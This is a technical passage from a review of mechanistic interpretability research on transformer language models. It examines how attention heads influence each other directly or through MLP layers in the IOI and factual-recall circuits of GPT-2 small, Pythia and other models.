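The copying test that Wang and colleagues used for name movers in effect treats the first MLP layer as an extension of the embedding, a second step in turning a token into the vector that later layers use. They took the residual stream at each name just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a name mover's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

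Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences such as numerals and months, and tested whether a head's OV matrix turns a number into the next one. Head 9.1 did so for 87.37% of the numerals from 1 to 97, while the average over all heads was 3.29%. Here too, the first MLP layer had already processed the number before the OV matrix was applied.

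Not every analysis needs that starting point. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* examined how GPT-2 medium completes syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". It took the token embeddings, without applying any MLP layer, and multiplied them by the OV matrix of head 11.10 and then by the unembedding. For the 26 capital letters, the head clearly lowered the score of whichever letter it read. So one head in a larger model can respond to bare embeddings in an interpretable way, at least for single letters. The result does not carry over to the name movers, which are in another model and handle names.

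If MLP layer 0 is an extension of the embedding, the effect of knocking it out can be explained simply, without mediation between heads. Averaging its output over prompts with random names removes the part of each name's vector that distinguishes it from other names, so the heads that match repeated names and the heads that copy names would both lose much of their input.

A component can mediate a sender's influence only if it comes after the sender. Of the circuit's 26 heads, 24 are in layer 2 or later, so MLP layer 0 runs before them. Knocking out MLP layer 0 had the largest effect of any single-layer knockout, but that effect can reflect mediation only for the two heads in layer 0, the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10.

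The output of heads 0.1 and 0.10 at the second "John" is part of what MLP layer 0 reads there. On ordinary text, head 0.10 attends mostly to the current token, which would fit the idea of treating MLP layer 0 as part of an extended embedding. When the current token is a repeated name, though, the head attends to the earlier occurrence. The input to MLP layer 0 then depends on context, and its output at the second "John" may differ from its output at the first. This computation can be described as a later head reading an enriched token, if MLP layer 0 counts as part of the embedding, or as a mediated route from head 0.1 to the S-inhibition heads, if it counts as an ordinary MLP layer. The mediated share for any layer-0 sender depends on that choice, so a paper that reports one needs to say how it treats MLP layer 0.

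### Frozen and recomputed MLPs in later work

If the MLPs were frozen instead, MLP layer 8 would keep its original output in the third run of the algorithm, and the saved query would contain only head 8.10's own change. Measures based on weight matrices alone describe the same direct route, so the comparable patching results are those with frozen MLPs.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, again recomputing the MLPs. It found the same chain, in which duplicate-token and induction heads feed inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, and the inhibition heads feed the queries of mover heads in layers 14 to 19.

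That model has one to seven MLP layers between its inhibition heads and mover heads, compared with one to three in GPT-2 small, so "direct" covers more nonlinear processing there because the model is deeper. Its counterfactual prompts also replace the repeated name with the other name, whereas the GPT-2 small experiments used three random names, and an MLP layer may respond differently to the two changes.

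The same study also tested a coloured-objects task, which helps show how far these links hold beyond one type of prompt. The model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and has to give the colour of one item. About 78% of the most important heads (25 of 32) are shared with the IOI circuit. The inhibition heads are active but spread their signal over all the colours, and the model answers correctly only 49.6% of the time. Adjusting four middle-layer heads to behave as they do in IOI raised accuracy to 93.7%, and the later heads changed in the way the IOI circuit predicts.

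That is good evidence that the link between inhibition and mover heads works across two quite different kinds of prompt, but it doesn't show why. The link may be a property of the weights connecting the heads, in which case it should hold for any input that makes the inhibition heads write the same output. Or the MLP layers in between may happen to respond similarly on both tasks. Patching with recomputed MLPs gives the same result in either case.

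It is unclear which convention some published results follow. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* used path patching to show that head 11.10 in GPT-2 medium depends on induction heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2. Four to six MLP layers lie between these heads and head 11.10. If the frozen activations include the MLP outputs, the result shows that the induction heads affect head 11.10 directly; otherwise, it shows only that they affect it without passing through other heads.

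Lan and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by treating each MLP layer as a node that their search could keep or discard, as the greater-than analysis had done. The search removes one component at a time and discards it if the model retains at least 80% of its performance. They found that several MLP layers matter for continuing sequences, and that removing MLP layer 9 alone reduced performance by more than 90%. They propose that head 9.1 brings the last number to the final token and that MLP layer 9 is mainly responsible for finding the next one.

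They also ran the 26 IOI heads together with all 12 MLP layers on the sequence tasks. Performance was slightly negative on all three, between −6.70% and −15.82% of the full model's, which means the model slightly favored repeating the last item over continuing the sequence. Keeping every MLP layer intact did not make up for having the wrong heads. This counts against the idea that the MLP layers in the IOI circuit do the task and the choice of heads hardly matters.

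### Estimating the mediated share

Running the algorithm under both conventions on the same heads and prompts would give a first estimate of how much of each link passes through MLPs. Let $C_{\mathrm{both}}$ be the drop in logit difference when the MLP layers between sender and receiver recompute, and $C_{\mathrm{direct}}$ the drop when they stay frozen. The estimated share is

$$1 - \frac{C_{\mathrm{direct}}}{C_{\mathrm{both}}}$$

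Wang and colleagues left the MLPs free to respond in all their path patching, so their paper gives $C_{\mathrm{both}}$ for the IOI heads but not the matching $C_{\mathrm{direct}}$. Measuring $C_{\mathrm{direct}}$ requires changing one step of the third run.

A third measurement can expose a defect in the estimate. An experimenter can feed the receiver only the changes in the MLP outputs while keeping the sender's own contribution at its original value. The resulting drop is $C_{\mathrm{mediated}}$. If the effects of the two routes were additive, $C_{\mathrm{direct}}$ and $C_{\mathrm{mediated}}$ would sum to $C_{\mathrm{both}}$, but they often will not because there is a softmax between the query and the output.

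Suppose a name mover attends only to "Mary" and "John", and its attention score for "Mary" is 4 higher. The softmax then gives "Mary" a weight of 0.982. The patched sender lowers the gap in scores by 2 through the direct route and by 2 through the MLP layers. Either change alone reduces the weight to 0.881, a drop of 0.101. Both together close the gap and reduce the weight to 0.5, a drop of 0.482. The formula above gives a mediated share of 79%, while dividing $C_{\mathrm{mediated}}$ by $C_{\mathrm{both}}$ gives 21%. Neither figure reflects that the two routes lowered the gap equally.

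Measuring earlier, at the attention scores, avoids much of this. A query is a linear function of the stream, apart from layer normalisation, and an attention score is linear in the query when the keys are fixed. In the example, the gap falls by 2 through each route, so measuring attention scores attributes exactly half of the effect to each. The logit difference is still useful for deciding whether a link matters, but the scores give a better measure of the split between routes. For value composition, the corresponding quantity is the receiver's output with its attention pattern held fixed.

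Shares are also hard to interpret when effects have opposite signs. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model through the S-inhibition heads' values but hurt it through the same heads' keys. Direct and mediated routes could oppose each other in the same way, and a share could then be negative or above 100%. In such cases, the separate drops are more informative than a percentage.

It is easiest to start with a pair of heads in neighbouring layers, such as head 8.10 to name mover 9.9 or induction head 6.9 to S-inhibition head 7.3, because only one MLP layer lies between them. Longer links need more runs, since the experimenter has to freeze the MLP layers in different combinations to find which ones carry the signal.

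### Learning the task without MLPs

These results don't show that IOI requires MLP layers. Adhikari trained attention-only models from scratch on a symbolic version in which each prompt consists of a start marker, three names and a marker where the model gives its answer. A model with one layer and one head narrowed the answer to the two distinct names in the prompt but gave each a probability of about 0.5. With two heads in the same layer, it reached perfect accuracy. One head raises the scores of both names, and the other raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's, so the wrong name's score roughly cancels when the outputs are added. Heads in the same layer cannot read each other's outputs, so this solution involves no composition.

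The task uses only six names and 60 possible prompts, and every training batch contained all 60, so perfect accuracy does not show that the model could handle unseen names or sentence patterns. GPT-2 small learned IOI as a by-product of predicting ordinary text, with MLP layers available throughout. Its heads may depend on those layers even though a model built only for this task can solve it without them.

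Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, where the second head can read the first head's output. To measure composition, he subtracted that output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy dropped by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. By these figures, values matter far more than keys, although the abstract attributes the composition mainly to queries and keys.

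Because no MLP layer lies between the two heads, the subtraction removes everything the first head contributes to the chosen input. In GPT-2 small, the same subtraction would be equivalent to patching with the MLP layers frozen. It would remove the S-inhibition heads' own output from the name movers' queries but leave whatever MLP layers 7, 8 and 9 had written in response to that output.

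## The same heads measured without patching

The path patching results for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small do not separate the direct route between heads from the route through MLP layers. Several methods measure the direct route between the same heads without patching, and the most recent also traces paths through MLP layers.

### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for how strongly a later head reads what an earlier head writes. For K-composition between a sender $h_1$ and a receiver $h_2$, it is

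$$\mathrm{CS}_K(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

Here $W_{OV}^{h_1}$ is the sender's OV circuit, $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ is the receiver's QK circuit, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when the sender writes in directions that the receiver uses to compute its keys. Dividing by the two norms removes the effect of the heads' weight sizes and keeps the score between 0 and 1. Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ instead, and V-composition uses the receiver's OV circuit.

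Unrelated heads score above 0, because two matrices with random orientations in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small would score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

The formula contains no MLP weights or activations, so it describes only the direct route. In the three-coordinate example, the receiver reads $0.5\,x_2 + x_3$, so the score is $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.45. The score is the same for every starting value of the stream, although the mediated share ranged from 0% to 89%.

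### A bug in the first scores

Elhage and colleagues first applied the score to a two-layer attention-only model. The only significant kind of composition in their diagram was K-composition between a single first-layer head and the induction heads. Chris Olah, a co-author, later published a correction explaining that a bug in the library that computed the norms had led them to misread the induction heads in that model.

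The numerator for K-composition is the norm of four matrices multiplied together, $W_Q^\top W_K W_O W_V$. To save computation, the library moved one matrix from one end of the chain to the other. Such a move leaves the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

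Both $AB$ and $BA$ have trace 0, but $AB$ is the zero matrix, with norm 0, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1.

According to Olah, the library had in effect measured how much an induction head builds its queries from the subspace that the previous-token head moves information into. An induction circuit needs that overlap, so the faulty score responded strongly to the previous-token link and filtered out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram still shows the link, but it also shows that two induction heads rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits the multi-token matching that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in a similar model.

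### Splitting heads into components

Even when computed correctly, the score works poorly on GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed it for pairs of heads that interact according to the IOI analysis. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. Singh and colleagues had also found the score very noisy outside toy models.

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose two heads each have 64 equally strong directions and communicate perfectly along one of them. That channel alone would give a score of 1/64, or 0.016. Combined with the random background of 0.036, it would raise the total only to about 0.039. Isolating the sender's one relevant direction before computing the score gives 1/8, or 0.125, more than three times the background.

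Merullo and colleagues isolate directions with the singular value decomposition, which writes a head's matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i=0}^{63} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece, or component, reads the residual stream along one direction $v_i$ and writes along another direction $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. A head in GPT-2 small works in 64 dimensions, so it has 64 components, numbered from strongest to weakest. Component 8.6.2 is component 2 of head 8.6. The researchers computed a composition score for each component.

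They tested one link of each kind from the IOI circuit.

| Sender | Receiver | Input | MLP layers between | Component scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | Induction head 5.5 | Keys | 1 | No component stands out |
| Duplicate-token head 3.0 | S-inhibition head 7.9 | Values | 4 | 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 far above the rest |
| S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name mover 9.9 | Queries | 1 or 2 | One component dominates in each head |

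For head 8.6, the score of component 8.6.2 with name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average of the head's components. Merullo and colleagues also recovered a large part of the IOI circuit without running the model, by starting from one component of head 7.9 and searching the weights in both directions. However, they judged the match by eye.

The negative result for keys is ambiguous. An S-inhibition head has to convey little more than "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second", which fits in one dimension. A previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before. That probably takes many dimensions, so no single component would stand out even if the whole signal travelled directly to head 5.5. The same result would also appear if MLP layer 4 rewrote the signal on the way.

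### Testing the components in the running model

Merullo and colleagues checked the S-inhibition components by editing the model's weights. They measured an inhibition score, which is name mover 9.9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. Deleting the top-scoring component of a single S-inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7–14%, though deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect.

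They also tried the reverse, keeping only one component in each of the four heads. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the component that composes most strongly with head 9.9, and to 0.04 when they kept the component each head writes to most strongly overall.

Another experiment replaced an S-inhibition head's output with a scaled copy of the output direction of one of its components. For component 8.10.1, the sign and size of the scaling determined whether head 9.9 avoided the first or the second name, regardless of which one was the subject. The replacement bypasses the S-inhibition head's attention, so the effect comes from the direction itself. Components of heads with other functions did not have the same effect.

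Patching the channel between minimally different prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference and made the model favour the other name 35% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had warned that patching a subspace can give a misleading picture of what it does. On the same two measures, they reported −8% and 0% for a baseline direction, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for this purpose. The channel, a direction taken from the weights, therefore performed nearly as well as one fitted to the task.

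The channel also matters in a quite different task, "laundry list", in which a first sentence lists several objects, a second repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing one. Setting three S-inhibition components according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. With the same intervention, accuracy on eight objects was about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved on four. Beyond nine or ten objects, the regions that correspond to single positions in the space of these three components became small and fragmented.

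### How much of this is direct?

These results are good evidence that the S-inhibition heads reach name mover 9.9 partly through the residual stream alone. Merullo and colleagues picked the components using only weights on the direct route, and removing them usually weakened the inhibition. If the MLP layers carried the whole signal, we would have little reason to expect the two measurements to agree. The size of the components alone doesn't explain the result, since the largest ones preserved almost none of the effect.

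The edits do not show what share of the signal is direct, because they change a head's output in a running model and the MLP layers respond to the change. MLP layer 8 reads head 8.6's output before head 9.9 does, and MLP layers 7 and 8 both read the outputs of heads 7.3 and 7.9. An MLP layer could read the same component as 9.9 and write something that 9.9 also uses, in which case deleting the component would remove both the direct and the indirect contribution. Repeating the edits with MLP layers 7 and 8 frozen would separate the two.

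The evidence for the duplicate-token link is more direct in one respect. Merullo and colleagues added vectors from the two-dimensional channel of head 3.0 to the residual stream immediately before the S-inhibition heads, at the position of one of the names, and this changed which name the model avoided. MLP layers 3 to 6, which normally lie between head 3.0 and head 7.9, could not process the added vectors, so the S-inhibition heads can evidently read them in their original form. The experiment does not show how much of the signal normally arrives in that form.

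A strong direct link between two heads may also have little effect on a given task. Merullo and colleagues searched for other heads that compose with 9.9 and found that component 8.3.0 had the strongest link, but deleting it changed the IOI inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to plausible continuations instead, since it attends to an earlier "pork" much more strongly from "eating" than from "drinking". Pushing the residual stream along its output direction made 9.9 attend slightly more to the same tokens on average, but the results were inconsistent.

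Merullo and colleagues could not compute Q- and K-composition scores for models with rotary position embeddings, which apply a position-dependent rotation between the query and key weights. Many newer models use these embeddings.

### Adding the prompt to the score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, also use the singular value decomposition, but they apply it to the attention scores the model computes on a particular prompt. They decompose the receiver's QK circuit, including its bias terms, so that the score between two tokens becomes a sum of 64 terms. They treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise and discard it. Usually 20 or fewer terms remain, often only two or three.

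The remaining terms define a few directions in which the receiver is reading on this prompt. To estimate how much an earlier head contributed, Franco and Crovella project that head's output onto them. For the query side, the contribution is

$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k^\top o$$

where $S$ is the set of remaining terms, $\sigma_k$ and $u_k$ are the strength and query-side direction of term $k$, and $o$ is what the earlier head wrote at that token. The key side uses the matching directions $v_k$. The calculation needs one ordinary run of the model and no counterfactual prompt.

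On 256 IOI prompts, the traces generally led back to heads that Wang and colleagues had already linked to the receiver, along with redundant paths. Franco and Crovella also found that the directions a head uses depend on the input, so a score computed from weights may count channels that are idle on a given prompt. Their own measure still covers only the direct route, because $o$ is the head's output alone. Any response an MLP layer makes to that output is attributed to the MLP layer, and they left the contributions of MLP layers to future work.

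### Heads and MLP layers in one format

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) includes MLP layers in the calculation by writing them in the same form as attention, $\phi(S)U$. Each layer computes selection scores $S$, applies a nonlinearity $\phi$ to them, and uses the result to weight a set of values $U$.

| | Attention head | MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection scores $S$ | Scaled query–key products, one per source position | Weighted sums of the stream, one per neuron |
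| Nonlinearity $\phi$ | Softmax | ReLU or GELU |
| Values $U$ | Vectors computed from the stream at each position | One fixed output vector per neuron |

With the query held fixed, the selection scores are linear in the residual stream for both kinds of layer (Chen and colleagues handle layer normalisation by reusing the scale from the actual run). Since the stream is a sum of component outputs, each score splits into one part per earlier component. Chen and colleagues condense these parts into a single number for each earlier component $k$ and reading position $i$:

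$$\mathrm{score}^{\mathrm{attn}}_k(i) = \operatorname{std}_s \,\langle X_i,\, c_{k,s} \rangle_{QK} \qquad\quad \mathrm{score}^{\mathrm{mlp}}_k(i) = \lVert c_{k,i}\, W_{\mathrm{up}} \rVert_2$$

$X_i$ is the stream at position $i$, and $c_{k,s}$ is what component $k$ wrote at position $s$. The angle brackets denote the attention score that the receiver's QK circuit would assign to the pair. The attention formula takes the standard deviation over source positions because adding the same constant to every attention score does not change a softmax. In the MLP formula, $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ holds the neurons' reading weights. A constant shift does change the output of a GELU or ReLU, so this formula takes the Euclidean norm of the contributions across neurons.

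To check these scores, the researchers cut a component's channel to later attention layers or to later MLP layers in five Pythia models and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between the score and the drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP layers. These results support the scores as a general guide. They don't show how much of a given head-to-head link passes through MLP layers, because the test covers all later layers of one kind at once.

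The full method, called UNPACK, traces a prediction backwards from a single run.

1. Give each component credit for how far its output raises the score of the predicted token.
2. Divide that credit among the values the component used, meaning source positions for a head and neurons for an MLP layer.
3. Divide each value's share among the earlier components that produced the corresponding selection score.
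4. Repeat until the credit reaches the token embeddings.

Step 3 can trace a head's keys alone, or its keys, queries and values together, with a third of the credit going to each. On 100 IOI prompts, tracing keys alone ranked the indirect object as the most important token at most 21% of the time, while the best version with all three inputs did so 97% of the time. Because the equal split is an assumption, the method cannot measure whether a link depends more on queries than on values.

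### IOI links in the backward trace

The trace can also start at a chosen head. Chen and colleagues started it at the receivers in the IOI circuit and ranked the earlier attention heads by the credit they received through the input that Wang and colleagues had identified. The table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head in the expected group, first without layer-0 heads and then with them. "Found" is how often the group appeared among the stored paths in the ranking without layer-0 heads.

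| Link | Input | Median rank from layer 1 | Found | Median rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Queries | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition heads | Values | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Induction to S-inhibition heads | Values | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Previous-token to induction heads | Keys | 3 | 98% | 7 |

All the links reappear, including the previous-token link for which Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component. The trace also suggests links outside the original account. For example, duplicate-token heads ranked first among contributors to the induction heads' queries.

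A control with three different names shows which credit depends on the task. In this control, the S-inhibition heads' credit to duplicate-token head 3.0 fell by 95% and their credit to induction head 5.5 by 92%, but their credit to head 0.1, another duplicate-token head, rose by 35%. Chen and colleagues conclude that layer-0 heads behave like a constant bias, writing at every position whether or not a name repeats. The high rank of layer-0 heads therefore isn't evidence that the S-inhibition heads use a duplicate signal from layer 0.

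MLP layers appear in the traced paths, but the IOI rankings include only attention heads, so they give no overall share for paths that contain an MLP layer. In one example prompt, the strongest path into the values of S-inhibition head 8.6 ran from the embedding of the repeated name through MLP layer 0 and received 14.5% of the positive credit. That path includes no earlier head, so it is little evidence about mediation between heads, though it fits the view of MLP layer 0 as an extension of the embedding. The next two paths ran through induction heads 5.5 and 6.9.

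Adding up the credit of all paths through MLP layers would not give a reliable share either. Chen and colleagues note that MLP layers and early heads accumulate credit simply because many paths run through them.

Credit also differs from the effect of an intervention. In the three-coordinate example with the stream beginning at $(1, 0, 0)$, the starting stream and the sender each contribute 1 to the neuron's weighted sum, and the neuron writes 2. A proportional split, as in step 3, credits the sender with 1 through the neuron and 0.5 through the direct route, so the mediated share is 67%. Patching gave 80%, because removing the sender switches the neuron off and removes its whole output of 2. With the stream starting at $(2, 0, 0)$, the mediated share is 80% by credit and 89% by patching. Credit understates the mediated route in both cases, but would overstate it if the neuron had a positive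 bias instead of −1.5. Chen and colleagues describe the method as a complement to interventions, since it decomposes what the model computed on an input and does not test what would happen if something changed.

On the greater-than task, they did rank MLP layers alongside heads. They compared the trace with the circuit found by path patching in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, leaving out the embedding, the layer-0 heads and MLP layer 0. Based on that circuit, MLP layer 9 should rely on head 9.1, and this head had a median rank of 3.5 among 55 contributors in the trace. For MLP layer 8, the best of the six expected heads ranked second among 60 contributors, and the weakest ranked 31st.

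The circuit also has seven heads that read values from MLP layers 1 to 3 at the start year's last two digits. For six of them, one of those layers ranked in the top three. So heads in the middle and later layers of GPT-2 small do read the outputs of earlier MLP layers. The comparison did not test which heads, if any, affect the outputs of MLP layers 1 to 3, so it covers only the second half of a path from one head through an MLP layer to another head.

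## Factual recall, where MLPs sit between gathering and extracting heads

Work on factual recall proposes a complete path from heads through MLP layers to other heads. A typical prompt is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which a model should complete with "basketball". Here "Michael Jordan" is the subject, "plays the sport of" is the relation and "basketball" is the attribute.

In this account, early heads gather the tokens of the name at its last token, "Jordan". MLP layers at that position look up what the model learned in training about the person and add it to the residual stream. Later heads then move the wanted attribute from that position to the end of the prompt.

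The middle step has to combine the first name and surname nonlinearly, which heads with fixed attention patterns cannot do. Their output is linear in the residual stream, so on the direct route the score for basketball over baseball is one number for the first name plus another for the surname, $f(\text{first}) + g(\text{last})$. Suppose, as an invented example, that Michael Jordan and Keith Smith play basketball while Michael Smith and Keith Jordan play baseball. The first two scores must be positive and the last two negative. But both pairs have the same total, $f(\text{Michael}) + f(\text{Keith}) + g(\text{Jordan}) + g(\text{Smith})$, which cannot be both positive and negative. MLP layers are the natural candidate for the nonlinear step, although attention patterns that vary with the name could also do some of it. Real names are easier than these, because many surnames are associated with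 a sport on their own.

### Blocking attention and removing MLPs

Geva, Bastings and colleagues proposed the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), after studying GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly.

They first stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information therefore reaches the last position from the relation first, then from the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the subject information comes mainly from the last subject token.

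Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream at that token and measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share, the attributes rate, rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

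The 88% figure shows that early MLP layers write much of the subject information. It does not test whether later heads use that information, because it comes from projecting the residual stream directly onto the vocabulary.

For the last step, Geva and colleagues looked at what each layer adds at the final position. They counted an extraction when the highest-scoring token of that addition, taken alone, was the token the model predicted. The table gives the share of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer.

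| What adds to the last position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention layers, subject tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention layers, all other tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| MLP layers | 31.3% | 41% |

The extracting heads do more than pass on an answer that already stands out in the subject's residual stream. When Geva and colleagues projected that stream onto the vocabulary at an extraction, the attribute ranked around 1,000th on average, but it ranked first in the attention layer's output.

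One experiment in the paper does connect the lookup to the later heads. Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's representation from layer 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20 instead of the current one, which lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. The later heads therefore need something that the intervening layers add at the subject tokens. However, the experiment removes the contributions of both the heads and the MLPs in those layers. Together with the 88% and 30% figures, it makes MLP mediation likely but does not isolate it.

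Some extractions may not need the lookup. Geva and colleagues multiplied token embeddings by the OV matrices of individual heads and projected the result onto the vocabulary. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head ranked the attribute among the top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. One head mapped "iPod" to "Apple". This test only approximates what heads do in the running model, where they read a residual stream that MLP layers have already changed, but it suggests that part of the association lies in the extracting heads' own weights.

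### The link from MLP layers to a head

Later the same year, *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined a narrower task in more detail, recalling which sport an athlete plays. The researchers chose 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. Each prompt began with one solved example, which matched Tiger Woods with golf.

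The team ran path patching with MLP layers as separate nodes. They first replaced one component's output at a time with its output for an athlete in another sport, only along the path to the logits. This singled out a few heads, the most important being head 16.20, which usually attends from the end of the prompt to the last token of the athlete's name. They then patched each component at that token, only along the path through head 16.20's values to the logits. Most of the effect came from the MLP layers before head 16.20, with a smaller contribution from a few earlier heads.

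This is the most direct evidence for the second half of the chain, because the patch changes only what one head reads from one MLP layer and so measures how much that head depends on the layer's output.

The same experiment found a strong direct route from head 16.20 to head 21.9. Head 16.20 also acts at the name's last token, where it typically attends to that same token and writes the sport into the residual stream. The second to sixth most important heads get much of their effect by reading this output, and for head 21.9 it was far larger than the other contributions. MLP layers lie between the two heads, but the patching treated each one as a separate node, so this result covers only the direct path through the residual stream. In this circuit, then, the extracting head depends mostly on MLP output, while the heads that reinforce it depend largely on head 16.20 directly.

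The team studied the first half of the chain by simplifying the model piece by piece. The classifier in the table is head 16.20's OV matrix followed by the unembedding for the three sports, so it comes from the model's weights and needs no training.

| Version of the model | Correct sport |
|---|---|
| Original | 100% |
| Everything from layer 16 replaced by the classifier | 98% |
| Classifier applied after layer 6 | about 90% |
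| Name alone as the prompt, no attention from layer 2 on, read after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with more MLP layers included | up to 94% |
| As in the last two rows, with MLP layer 1 also averaged out | 81% and 90% |

Removing attention layer 0 or layer 1 severely damaged recall, while removing all later attention had little effect. The heads that matter for the lookup therefore finish gathering information by the end of layer 1. At that point, a linear classifier cannot read the sport well from the residual stream. MLP layers 2 to 6 then make it readable without further attention.

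These results also address the gap in the argument about names. For athletes whose names have two tokens, fixing the attention patterns of the early heads reduced accuracy only slightly more. With those patterns fixed, the input to the lookup is a sum of one vector for each name plus a constant, so the nonlinear combining has to happen in the MLP layers.

MLP layer 0 is less of a problem here than in GPT-2 small, where two duplicate-token heads write into its input. Pythia runs attention and MLP layers in parallel, so MLP layer 0 reads only the token's embedding, and a second embedding table could replace it exactly.

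The team did not patch an early head's output along the single path through the MLP layers to head 16.20, so this link in the chain remains untested. They only removed the early heads entirely and patched the MLP-to-head path separately. It is also unclear how much of the measured MLP effect comes from lookup. MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 had especially large effects on head 16.20's values, although the sport was mostly readable by layer 6. The team suspects that these layers amplify a signal from earlier layers.

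### Other model families

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, which damages recall, and then restored single components to their clean outputs. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP layers at the last subject token helped most. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also helped a lot. They conclude that the Qwen-based models store facts largely in early attention.

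Their second intervention instead restores the state at the subject and then holds either the attention or the MLP output at its noisy value, so that the restored information cannot pass through that component. The table shows how much the benefit of restoring fell when they did this at the layers where that benefit was most concentrated.

| Model | MLP held at noisy value | Attention held at noisy value |
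|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

Choe and colleagues consider this test unreliable for attention, since information can take other routes when one attention layer is blocked. They put more weight on a third test, which sets the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counts how many of the model's top 50 predictions relate to the subject. In this test, removing early attention substantially hurt Qwen models. But results varied within model families. LLaMA-3.2 3B also depended on early attention, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

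The three tests are easier to reconcile if early attention gathers the name and MLP layers look up facts about it. Removing the gathering heads should then damage recall in any model, as it did in Pythia, even if those heads store no facts. Restoring their clean output should help, because later MLP layers then receive a clean representation of the name. Holding the MLP layers at their noisy outputs should remove most of that benefit, and it did in all four models.

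This test is close to comparing frozen with recomputed MLP layers, and the MLP column resembles a mediated share. But Choe and colleagues restored the whole stream at the subject rather than one head's output, and measured the final probability rather than a later head's input, so the figures don't give the share for any pair of heads. The account also doesn't explain why early attention matters more in Qwen. Choe and colleagues suggest that the way models split names into tokens, or some detail of the architecture, may be responsible.

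### Several sources that add up

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) make a more specific challenge to the last step of the account. In Geva and colleagues' version, the relation first reaches the last position, then acts as a query that picks one attribute out of many. Chughtai and colleagues argue that the model mostly adds up separate contributions, none of which has to find the answer alone. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia 2.8B. They measured how much each head's output directly raises the score of the right answer, and split that amount by the tokens the head read from.

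Four kinds of contribution emerged:

- Subject heads read from the subject and raise its attributes, whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises "basketball".
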